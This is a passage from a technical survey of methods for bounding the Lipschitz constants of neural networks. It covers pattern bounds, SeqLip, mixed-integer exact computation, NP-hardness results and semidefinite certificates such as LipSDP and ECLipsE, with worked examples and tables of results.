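The bound θ combines norms of blocks of weight matrices. When each activation acts on a single neuron, a more direct bound is possible. Combettes and Pesquet let every neuron take any slope that its activation allows and look for the combination that stretches some input difference the most. The result is the pattern bound:

ϑ = max ‖W_m Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ Λ₁ W₁‖.

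Each Λₖ runs over the diagonal matrices with entries in [1 − 2αₖ, 1], the slope interval of an αₖ-averaged activation. For ReLU, this interval is [0, 1].

To see that ϑ is a valid bound, take two inputs x and y. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the difference it receives by the slope of a chord of its activation, so the layer as a whole multiplies the vector of differences by some permitted Λ₁. Repeating this for every layer gives

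f(x) − f(y) = W_m Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ Λ₁ W₁ (x − y).

The argument uses no derivatives, so kinks cause no difficulty, and it works in any norm.

### Extreme slopes are enough

The definition allows infinitely many slopes, but only the two ends of each interval matter. If all the slopes except one are fixed, the matrix product has the form A + tB, where t is the remaining slope. By the triangle inequality, its norm is a convex function of t. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so moving t to that end never lowers the norm. Doing this for each neuron in turn gives a pattern of extreme slopes whose norm is at least as large as that of the original pattern. For a ReLU network with n hidden neurons, ϑ is therefore the largest of 2ⁿ matrix norms.

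To compare ϑ with θ, write each Λₖ as (1 − αₖ)I + αₖΘₖ, where Θₖ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Expanding the product gives one term for each set of cuts, and bounding every term separately gives θ. Setting all slopes to 1 is also permitted, so

‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖ ≤ ϑ ≤ θ.

θ is larger because each of its terms may assume a different worst-case input direction, while ϑ uses one direction and one pattern throughout.

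Unlike θ, ϑ does not depend on how each neuron is scaled, because the scaling factors cancel. Rescaling one neuron of network A by 100 raises θ from 1 to 50 but leaves ϑ at 1.

In a ReLU network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, scaling explains the whole difference between the two bounds. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. Let P be the sum of the positive products uᵢvᵢ, and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The worst pattern switches on only the neurons of one sign, so ϑ = max(P, N). With the best scaling, the product bound is P + N, and

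θ = ½ |P − N| + ½ (P + N) = max(P, N).

Larger networks usually have a gap that rescaling cannot close. In Combettes and Pesquet's experiment with 1,000 random three-layer networks, ϑ averaged 0.45 times the product bound, with a low of 0.24, while θ averaged 0.67 times the bound. Each network had only 16 hidden neurons, but finding ϑ still meant comparing 65,536 activation patterns.

Their two-layer example has positive weights and an activation that mixes neurons by applying tanh between two reflections of the hidden vector. To handle this activation, they move the reflections into the two weight matrices, leaving an ordinary tanh layer, for which ϑ is defined. This gives ϑ = 59.54, compared with 60.50 for θ and 66.29 for the product bound.

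In this example, ϑ is the true Lipschitz constant. The worst pattern gives the first neuron slope 1 and the second neuron slope 0. Because the first weight matrix is invertible, we can choose an input that sends 0 to the first neuron, where tanh has slope 1, and an arbitrarily large number to the second, where the slope is almost 0. The Jacobian norm can therefore be made arbitrarily close to 59.54.

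### Patterns that no input produces

In network B, the worst pattern switches on both neurons, which gives ϑ = 2. No input produces this pattern, and the true constant is 1. In a chain of ten copies of B, ϑ is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1, so ϑ can overestimate the true constant by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

For ReLU networks, however, ϑ is the smallest valid bound that uses only the weights. Given the worst pattern, we can choose the biases layer by layer so that, at the input x = 0, every neuron that should be on receives 1 and every other neuron receives −1. The pattern then holds in a small ball around 0, and the Jacobian there has norm ϑ, so ϑ is the largest Lipschitz constant that any choice of biases can produce.

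With one hidden layer, ϑ is exact for every choice of biases if the rank of W₁ equals the number of hidden neurons, because W₁x + b can then take any value. This requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, so Network B, which has one input and two hidden neurons, does not meet the condition.

### Non-negative weights

When no weight is negative, finding the worst pattern requires no search. Each entry of the matrix product is a sum over paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. Switching off a neuron removes non-negative terms, so it cannot increase any entry. For matrices with non-negative entries, larger entries mean a larger norm. The worst pattern therefore has every neuron on, and

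ϑ = ‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖.

A single run of Gram iteration can bound this norm. For ReLU networks, the norm is also the true Lipschitz constant, because raising all the inputs far enough switches on every neuron whose value depends on them.

Combettes and Pesquet prove the formula for ϑ under the weaker condition that all paths ending at the same output have the same sign. Network B meets this condition, since its two paths have weights 1 · 1 and (−1) · (−1). The formula correctly gives ϑ = 2, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. When some weights are negative, there may be no input that switches on all the neurons.

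The formula can fail for activations that mix neurons, even if all the weights are positive. In the tanh example above, ‖W₂W₁‖ is 54.72, less than the true constant of 59.54. Moving the reflections into the weights makes both incoming weights of the second hidden neuron negative and leaves all the outgoing weights positive, so paths through the two neurons have opposite signs.

### Bounds from absolute values

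For weights of any sign, taking the absolute value of every entry gives an upper bound on ϑ:

ϑ ≤ ‖ |W_m| ⋯ |W₁| ‖.

The Euclidean version of this bound can be worse than the product bound. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has norm √2, but its absolute value has norm 2. The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ versions are never worse than the product bound. The ℓ∞ version also takes very little computation. It only requires passing a vector of ones through |W₁|, |W₂| and so on, without biases or activations, and taking the largest entry of the result.

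Pintore and Després compared this bound with θ and with their sharper version of θ, which takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices within each block. The table gives averages for random three-layer networks, and results for the six-hidden-layer ReLU approximation of x² and a convolutional network trained on MNIST.

| Bound | Random networks, ℓ∞ (share of product bound) | x², ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ₁ | MNIST, ℓ∞ |
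|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 1 | 2,049 | 13,480 | 638,800 |
| Absolute values | 0.55 | 7 | 3,790 | 160,200 |
| θ | 0.45 | 66 | 2,488 | 100,700 |
| Sharper version of θ | 0.29 | 1.98 | 1,216 | 38,320 |
| ϑ | 0.14 | 1.98 | – | – |

Neither θ nor the absolute-value bound is always better. In the x² network, the absolute weights of the paths for each term of the series add up to 1, so the absolute-value bound is 1 plus the number of hidden layers, while θ grows exponentially. In the random networks, many paths cancel. θ captures part of this cancellation because it multiplies neighbouring matrices before taking norms, whereas taking absolute values removes the cancellation completely.

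Training can also change the order of the bounds. When Pintore and Després trained the same MNIST architecture with a strong penalty on large weights, the absolute-value bound in the ℓ₁ norm fell to 185 and θ fell to 234. The product bound was 774, and the sharper version of θ was 123. Test accuracy was 95% to 97%, compared with 97% to 98% without the penalty.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux reduce the cost of the search by treating one activation layer at a time. Their method, SeqLip, starts from the singular value decomposition Wₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, where Uₖ and Vₖ are orthogonal and Σₖ contains the singular values. It then splits each inner Σₖ into two square roots, one for each neighbouring activation layer. With three weight matrices, the bound is

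max ‖Σ₃V₃ᵀ Λ₂ U₂Σ₂^½‖ · max ‖Σ₂^½V₂ᵀ Λ₁ U₁Σ₁‖,

where the first maximum is over Λ₂ and the second over Λ₁. For hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, the search covers 1,024 + 64 = 1,088 patterns instead of 65,536.

SeqLip never exceeds the product bound, and with one hidden layer it equals ϑ. In deeper networks, it can miss interactions between layers that are not neighbours. Suppose W₁ is diagonal with entries (4, 1), W₂ is the identity and W₃ is diagonal with entries (1, 4). Then ϑ is 4, because the outer layers stretch different directions, but SeqLip gives 4 · 4 = 16, the same as the product bound.

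The largest gains occur when each matrix has one dominant singular value and the corresponding directions are random. Two random unit vectors u and v in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, because the positive and negative terms uᵢvᵢ in their inner product nearly cancel. The worst pattern switches off all the terms of one sign. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the size of the remaining sum tends to 1/π, or about 0.32, as the dimension grows. Each activation layer then reduces the bound by a factor of about π, so the bound for a network with five weight matrices, and therefore four activation layers between them, shrinks by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

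Trained networks gain less. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to approximate the true Lipschitz constant well.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, SeqLip is almost eight times smaller than the product bound but still 144 times the value from the grid search.

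In Pintore and Després's random networks, SeqLip averaged 0.33 times the product bound in the ℓ∞ norm, a better average than θ's. But its ratios varied more, from 0.16 to 0.68, compared with 0.37 to 0.58 for θ.

An exhaustive search is practical only up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which may stop at a pattern that is not the worst. For very large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can make the result too small. On the 20-neuron networks, the error from gradient ascent was below 0.01%, but similar accuracy is not guaranteed on larger ones. Their value of 5.45 million for AlexNet, compared with a product bound of 36.2 million, is therefore an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

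### Exact computation

To find the true constant, an algorithm must consider only the patterns that some input produces. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP does this with mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It computes the local constant over a bounded region in the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm.

LipMIP gives each ReLU neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron's input z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. A standard way to link a to z is

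l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua,

which forces a = 1 when z is positive and a = 0 when z is negative. The same variables appear in the gradient calculation, where each neuron multiplies a number g by a. If |g| ≤ G, four linear inequalities make y equal to ag:

−Ga ≤ y ≤ Ga, g − G(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ g + G(1 − a).

The solver then maximizes the norm of the gradient over all inputs in the region. Without the constraints that link a to z, it would search over all patterns, as in the definition of ϑ.

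When z is exactly 0, the constraints allow both values of a. In network B, both neurons receive 0 at x = 0, so the program may set both variables to 1 and return 2 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by requiring the network to be in general position, which, for a network with one input, means that no two neurons switch at the same point. Almost all networks meet this condition. Network B also meets it after a tiny change in one bias, but its constant then depends on the direction of the change. The function ReLU(x − ε) − ReLU(−x) has constant 1 for any small ε > 0, while ReLU(x + ε) − ReLU(−x) has slope 2 between −ε and 0, so an arbitrarily small change in a bias can double the true constant.

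The main tests of LipMIP used networks with 60 hidden neurons, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and networks with 70 hidden neurons, trained on synthetic data. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds on the first group and 39 seconds on the second, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Checking all 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) patterns of the smaller networks would be impossible in practice. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to work for large image classifiers.

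Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 also gives a valid bound and turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Solving that program took less than a quarter of a second and gave bounds 39% too high on the digit networks and 362% too high on the synthetic-data networks.

Branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers use internally, can also compute the Lipschitz constant directly. The algorithm computes an upper bound with some neurons undecided, then picks one of them and bounds its on and off cases separately. If the upper bound for a case is below a gradient norm already found, the algorithm can discard that case and every activation pattern in it. At worst, it discards almost nothing and the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

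Kuang and colleagues list two methods of this kind, from 2021 and 2025, and a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints from 2024. They also mention a 2026 method that combines an exponential-time search with semidefinite certificates. All four can take exponential time.

### Hardness of the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved NP-hardness for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The problem is to decide, given the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a number ℓ, whether the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ.

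The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem: maximizing a quadratic function σᵀHσ over all vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1, where H is positive definite. Write H as a sum of terms hᵢhᵢᵀ, use the vectors hᵢ as the columns of W₁, and let W₂ be a row of ones. If Λ has diagonal σ, the entries of the row W₂ΛW₁ are hᵢᵀσ, and

‖W₂ΛW₁‖² = Σ (hᵢᵀσ)² = σᵀHσ.

The largest value of this expression is ϑ². Because H has full rank, W₁x can take any value, so every activation pattern occurs and ϑ equals the true Lipschitz constant. An algorithm that computes either ϑ or the true constant would therefore solve the original problem.

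The same construction shows that computing ϑ is NP-hard even when every pattern is reachable, because the number of patterns alone makes the problem hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either quantity for all networks.

### Approximation and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Jordan and Dimakis show that even approximating the local ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants is hard for ReLU networks with one output. They prove that, for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of order d^(1−c) of the exact value, where d is the length of the network's description. The proof is a reduction from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two of them connected.

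The theorem as stated rests on a false assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Luo and colleagues still gave the result under this assumption in July 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, in the same month.

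The reduction, which turns a good approximation algorithm for Lipschitz constants into one for independent sets, is still valid. In a 2007 paper that Jordan and Dimakis cite, David Zuckerman proved that approximating the largest clique within this kind of factor is NP-hard. The same holds for independent sets, because swapping connected and unconnected pairs of vertices turns cliques into independent sets. The inapproximability result therefore follows from P ≠ NP, a weaker assumption that is still open and that the refutation does not affect.

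P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Proving that exact computation must take time exponential in the number of neurons would require a stronger assumption, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer serve as one.

### Few inputs or narrow layers

Hardness results for general networks leave open whether restricted networks are easier. One useful restriction is a small number of inputs. With one hidden layer, the n neurons divide the d-dimensional input space into at most

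C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ⋯ + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For 100 neurons and two inputs, this is 5,051, so an algorithm can check every region. For any fixed d, the number of regions grows only polynomially with n. For 784 inputs and 100 neurons, however, the formula gives 2¹⁰⁰.

Depth removes this advantage. The sawtooth construction has one input and two neurons per layer, yet each additional layer doubles the number of linear pieces. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Verification here means deciding whether some input makes the output satisfy a given linear condition. With one neuron per layer, the function is monotone and has only polynomially many pieces, so verification and computing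 the Lipschitz constant are both easy. The complexity of verification for widths 2 and 3 remains open.

The hardness proof encodes the values of n true-or-false variables as the digits of a single real number. A subnetwork with two neurons per layer checks whether the input is close to one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings, and further layers check the clauses of a 3-SAT formula.

The result for width 4 also has a consequence for Lipschitz constants. Suppose we want to know whether a network N ever reaches a threshold τ. If N(0) is at least τ, the answer is yes. Otherwise, choose a number c slightly below τ and consider the function

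g(x) = ReLU(N(x) − c).

The maximum of N is a rational number with a description of polynomial length. We can therefore choose c so close to τ that the maximum cannot lie strictly between them, and N(0) is at most c. If N never reaches τ, then g is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If N reaches τ, then g is positive somewhere but 0 at x = 0, so its constant is positive. An algorithm that approximated the constant within any finite factor would have to distinguish these two cases, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P = NP, even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer.

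The networks in this proof are highly atypical. Bournez and colleagues note that, for a formula with n variables and m clauses, the layers that check the clauses have a combined Lipschitz constant of order 4 raised to a power proportional to mn.

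## Semidefinite certificates and their closed-form relatives

Computing the pattern bound ϑ requires a search over combinations of slopes, which is NP-hard. LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) avoids this search by adding up the slope inequalities of all the neurons, each with its own multiplier, and choosing multipliers for which the sum proves a Lipschitz bound. Finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound is a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time.

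### From one neuron to a matrix inequality

Take two inputs and follow their difference through the network. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the inputs and Δₖ the difference between the outputs of hidden layer k. The biases cancel, so the activations in layer k receive the difference WₖΔₖ₋₁. For a single neuron, write u for the difference it receives and h for the difference in its output. If its slopes lie in [0, 1], then h² ≤ hu, or

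h(u − h) ≥ 0.

The inequality still holds after multiplication by a number λ ≥ 0, the neuron's multiplier. Collect the multipliers of layer k in a diagonal matrix Tₖ and add up the inequalities of all the hidden neurons, with a factor of 2 for convenience:

2 Σ Δₖᵀ Tₖ (WₖΔₖ₋₁ − Δₖ) ≥ 0, summed over k = 1, …, m − 1.

The output difference is W_mΔ_{m−1}. Suppose we can find multipliers and a number ρ with

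ρ‖Δ₀‖² − ‖W_mΔ_{m−1}‖² ≥ 2 Σ Δₖᵀ Tₖ (WₖΔₖ₋₁ − Δₖ)

for all vectors Δ₀, …, Δ_{m−1}, whether or not the network can produce them. For differences that the network does produce, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the output difference is at most √ρ times as long as the input difference. √ρ is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound.

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic form that must never be negative, which means that its matrix must be positive semidefinite. With three layers, the matrix has these blocks:

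| | Δ₀ | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₀ | ρI | −W₁ᵀT₁ | 0 |
| Δ₁ | −T₁W₁ | 2T₁ | −W₂ᵀT₂ |
| Δ₂ | 0 | −T₂W₂ | 2T₂ − W₃ᵀW₃ |

A deeper network adds more rows of the same kind. Each slope inequality involves only two neighbouring layers, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. Since ρ and the multipliers appear linearly in the matrix, minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program.

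Any multipliers that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, so the solver does not have to reach the minimum. But rounding errors can leave the solver's matrix slightly indefinite, so a strict certificate needs a final check and possibly a slightly larger ρ.

### The two small networks by hand

In networks A and B, an input difference d reaches the first neuron as d and the second as −d. Let h₁ and h₂ be the resulting output differences. For network A, with the same multiplier t for both neurons, the quadratic form is

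ρd² − (h₁ + h₂)² − 2t h₁(d − h₁) − 2t h₂(−d − h₂).

With t = 1 and ρ = 1, it equals (d − h₁ + h₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives the true constant for network A, which is 1.

For network B, h₁ − h₂ replaces h₁ + h₂ in the second term. With t = 2 and ρ = 4, the form becomes

(2d − h₁ + h₂)² + 2(h₁ + h₂)²,

which proves a bound of 2. No other multipliers can improve on this. For h₁ = d and h₂ = −d, both slope terms vanish whatever their multipliers, and the form reduces to ρd² − 4d², so ρ must be at least 4.

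### Why LipSDP cannot fall below ϑ

The differences that rule out a smaller bound for network B correspond to both neurons having slope 1, a pattern that no input produces. The same argument works for every network. Choose any slopes between 0 and 1, collect those of layer k in a diagonal matrix Dₖ, and set Δₖ = DₖWₖΔₖ₋₁. A neuron with slope s then has h = su, so

h(u − h) = s(1 − s)u² ≥ 0.

These differences satisfy every slope inequality, so the certificate must cover them too. Therefore √ρ is at least ‖W_m D_{m−1} ⋯ D₁W₁‖ for every choice of slopes, and hence at least ϑ.

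The LipSDP bound can be larger than ϑ. Unless P = NP, it must be larger for some networks, because computing ϑ is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. A small example has two inputs and three ReLU neurons. The incoming weights are unit vectors at 120° to each other, and the outgoing weights are all 1. Switching on any one or two neurons gives a gradient of length 1, and switching on all three gives 0, so ϑ = 1. By symmetry, LipSDP can use the same multiplier for all three neurons. The best multiplier is 3/2, which gives ρ = 9/8 and a bound of √ρ ≈ 1.06.

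In trained networks, the gap between LipSDP and ϑ can also be small. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP's bounds were below both θ and SeqLip, and close to ‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖, the norm of the network without its activations. This norm is a lower bound on ϑ, so LipSDP came close to ϑ, the best bound that uses only the weights. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that LipSDP was almost exact because they treated the norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. But the norm can exceed the true constant, as it does for network B, so the true constants of the trained networks may be much smaller than LipSDP's bounds.

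### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

The version described so far, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier per hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier per hidden layer, so Tₖ is a multiple of the identity. This makes the program faster to solve but can make the bound much looser, because the LipSDP-Layer bound depends on how each neuron is scaled.

In Network A, dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 makes h₁ 100 times smaller. LipSDP-Neuron can compensate by raising that neuron's multiplier from 1 to 10,000, so its bound stays at 1. LipSDP-Layer must use the same multiplier for both neurons, so its bound rises from 1 to 50.

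Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. With 3,000 neurons, the times were 735 and 473 seconds. For deep networks, they split the network into short blocks, bound each block separately and multiply the results. With blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes for 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Splitting reintroduces some of the looseness of the product bound because it ignores how neighbouring blocks line up.

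### The invalid coupled version

The original paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. With slopes in [0, 1], the extra inequality for neurons i and j is

(hᵢ − hⱼ)² ≤ (hᵢ − hⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ).

This inequality is false in general. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, so the input differences are 1.5 and 1, while the output differences are 0 and 1. The left-hand side is then 1 and the right-hand side is −0.5.

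The mistake is in a lemma whose proof applies a result about two points on the graph of a single function. The proof uses the function that maps the change in a neuron's input to the change in its output, but this function depends on the neuron's starting input. Two neurons with the same activation but different starting inputs can have different functions, so the result does not apply.

The error can lead to false certificates. Another example by Pauli and colleagues is a tanh network that computes

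tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which is close to cos x between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input difference, so the right-hand side of the false inequality is 0. This forces the two output differences to be equal, and they then cancel in the output. LipSDP-Network can therefore "prove" that the Lipschitz constant is smaller than any positive number.

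*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) constructs layers that satisfy the certificate automatically, and it confirms that the multiplier matrix must be diagonal. The other two versions of LipSDP use diagonal matrices, so they remain valid. If all neurons share one activation, a chord between the inputs of two different neurons does give a true inequality, but it involves the inputs themselves, including the biases, and LipSDP's matrix contains only differences.

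### The product bound as a special case

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers in LipSDP. In the notation used here, every neuron in layer k gets the multiplier

tₖ = ‖W_m‖² ⋯ ‖W_{k+1}‖²,

the squared product of the norms of the later layers. To check this choice, rewrite the slope terms with the identity

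2Δₖᵀ(WₖΔₖ₋₁ − Δₖ) = ‖WₖΔₖ₋₁‖² − ‖Δₖ‖² − ‖WₖΔₖ₋₁ − Δₖ‖².

With t₀ = ρ and t_m = 1, the quadratic form becomes the sum of

tₖ₋₁‖Δₖ₋₁‖² − tₖ‖WₖΔₖ₋₁‖² for k = 1, …, m, and
tₖ‖WₖΔₖ₋₁ − Δₖ‖² for k = 1, …, m − 1.

If ρ is the square of the product bound, then tₖ₋₁ = tₖ‖Wₖ‖² in every layer, so no term of the first kind is negative. Terms of the second kind are never negative, so the condition holds.

LipSDP is therefore never worse than the product bound, even with one multiplier per layer. It can be tighter because it uses the terms of the second kind, which the product bound omits. These terms measure how much each activation changes the difference it receives. In network A, they allow the multiplier to fall from 2 to 1 and ρ from 4 to 1.

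### Solving one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it becomes too large for deep networks. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses the matrix's block structure to replace the single large condition with a sequence of small ones.

Divide the matrix by ρ, so that its first block is I, and let Sₖ = Tₖ/ρ. The terms of the quadratic form that contain Δ₀ are then

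‖Δ₀‖² − 2Δ₁ᵀS₁W₁Δ₀.

For a fixed Δ₁, the smallest value of this expression is −‖W₁ᵀS₁Δ₁‖², at Δ₀ = W₁ᵀS₁Δ₁. Substituting this value eliminates Δ₀ and leaves a form in the remaining differences. Eliminating Δ₁ and the later differences in the same way gives the recursion

M₀ = I, Mₖ = 2Sₖ − Sₖ Wₖ Mₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wₖᵀ Sₖ.

Provided that M₁, …, M_{m−1} are all positive definite, the smallest valid ρ for these Sₖ is

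ρ = ‖W_m M_{m−1}⁻¹ W_mᵀ‖.

The decomposition is exact, so optimizing all the Sₖ jointly would give the same bound as LipSDP. Each matrix Mₖ is no larger than a single layer.

Each Mₖ also has a geometric meaning, since the slope inequalities up to layer k imply

ΔₖᵀMₖΔₖ ≤ ‖Δ₀‖².

For input changes of length at most 1, every change in the output of layer k therefore lies in the ellipsoid vᵀMₖv ≤ 1. A larger Mₖ gives a smaller ellipsoid and a tighter bound.

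ECLipsE chooses the multipliers S₁, S₂, and so on in order. At each layer, it solves a small semidefinite program for the Sₖ that minimizes the bound for the part of the network ending with Wₖ₊₁. With one hidden layer, this part is the whole network, so ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron give the same bound. In deeper networks, ECLipsE's bound can be looser because it chooses each Sₖ without considering the weights after Wₖ₊₁.

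### ECLipsE-Fast and the constant c

ECLipsE-Fast replaces each of the small programs with a formula. Let Fₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ. The method uses one multiplier per layer:

Sₖ = I / ‖Fₖ‖.

Among all multiples sI of the identity, this choice makes the smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ as large as possible. That eigenvalue is 2s − s²‖Fₖ‖, which has its maximum, 1/‖Fₖ‖, at s = 1/‖Fₖ‖. Hence ‖Mₖ⁻¹‖ is at most ‖Fₖ‖, and

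‖Fₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ₊₁‖² ‖Fₖ‖.

Repeating this step through all the layers shows that the ECLipsE-Fast bound never exceeds the product bound. However, no eigenvalue of Mₖ is larger than 2/‖Fₖ‖, so each hidden layer can improve the bound by a factor of at most √2.

Network A reaches this limit. Its first layer has ‖F₁‖ = 2, so S₁ = ½I, and M₁ has eigenvalue ½ in the direction (1, −1) and 1 in the direction (1, 1). The second weight matrix is (1, 1), which gives ρ = 2 and a bound of √2. Network B's second weight matrix is (1, −1), which gives ρ = 4 and a bound of 2. ECLipsE-Fast therefore matches LipSDP on network B but not on network A.

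ECLipsE-Fast is too cautious for network A because it chooses S₁ without looking at W₂. It protects against the direction (1, −1), which the first layer stretches most, although W₂ ignores that direction. Syed and Hu therefore add a free constant:

Sₖ = c I / ‖Fₖ‖, with 0 < c < 2.

They call this bound ECLipsE-SN, and c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. In a direction where Fₖ has eigenvalue f‖Fₖ‖, with f between 0 and 1, Mₖ has eigenvalue (2c − c²f)/‖Fₖ‖. The best c is 1 when f = 1 and close to 2 when f is close to 0, as in directions that the earlier layers barely reach. Values of c below 1 shrink Mₖ in every direction, so only the range from 1 to 2 is useful.

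For the two small networks, the formula gives √(2/c) for network A and 2/√(c(2 − c)) for network B.

| c | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ECLipsE-Fast) | 1.414 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 1.240 | 2.097 |
| 1.9 | 1.026 | 4.588 |
| approaching 2 | approaching 1 | growing without limit |

As c approaches 2, the bound for network A approaches its true constant, but c cannot equal 2 because M₁ would then have no inverse. The best c depends on the network, so Syed and Hu try several values, each shared by all layers, and keep the smallest bound.

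More generally, the recursion works with any diagonal Sₖ whose inverse is larger than ½Fₖ in the matrix order. The same paper derives three other bounds from this condition. ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of Fₖ. This avoids computing a norm at every layer. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the neurons before taking the row sums. ECLipsE-Shift separates the diagonal of ½Fₖ from the rest and applies a norm bound only to the rest. All four bounds are valid, so the smallest can be used.

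Because any c between 0 and 2 is allowed, these methods tolerate errors in the intermediate norms. If power iteration underestimates ‖Fₖ‖ by 1%, this has the same effect as raising c by about 1%, so the bound may change slightly but remains valid. Only the last norm, which gives ρ, must not be underestimated. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) suggests computing the norms in ECLipsE-Fast with Gram iteration, which approaches each norm from above.

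### Running time and tightness

For ℓ hidden layers of w neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the number of operations grows like ℓ⁴w⁴ for LipSDP, ℓw⁴ for ECLipsE and ℓw³ for ECLipsE-Fast. They tested the methods on a laptop with a 15-minute limit, using random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. The table shows their results for 80 neurons per layer, with each bound as a share of the product bound.

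| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
| 100 | over 15 min | 0.557 (157 s) | over 15 min | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher. ECLipsE-Fast's bound was similarly close to LipSDP-Layer's, so choosing multipliers layer by layer loosened the bounds only slightly on these networks. Restricting each layer to a single multiplier loosened them much more.

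Width limits ECLipsE more than depth does. With 50 layers of 200 neurons, it took 23 minutes, and with 300 neurons per layer it exceeded a 30-minute limit. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

The test networks were probably unusual. The paper describes their weights as normally distributed, but the results do not fit weights with mean zero. With such weights and one hidden layer of 80 neurons, the last weight matrix would be almost perpendicular to the directions that the first layer stretches, and ECLipsE-Fast would give about 0.72 times the product bound. The reported ratio is 0.92, which is what weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would produce. Those weights are all positive, so the true Lipschitz constant would be ‖W_m ⋯ W₁‖, roughly 0.78 times the product bound at 20 layers and 0.56 times at 100 layers,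 close to ECLipsE's values. The timings are still informative, but the ratios provide little evidence about networks in which positive and negative weights cancel.

The paper's figures for θ also appear to be wrong. With only one hidden layer, θ cannot be less than half the product bound, but for 80 neurons the paper lists 0.403 for θ and 0.875 for the product bound. The listed θ values are about half of LipSDP-Layer's at every size, which makes θ look like the most accurate method. A missing factor of 2 would explain this, since doubling the values brings them almost exactly in line with LipSDP-Layer's.

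Trained networks provide a better test of the closed-form bounds. Syed and Hu used four MNIST classifiers, described as three-layer networks, from the ECLipsE experiments.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-SN, c = 1.3 | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
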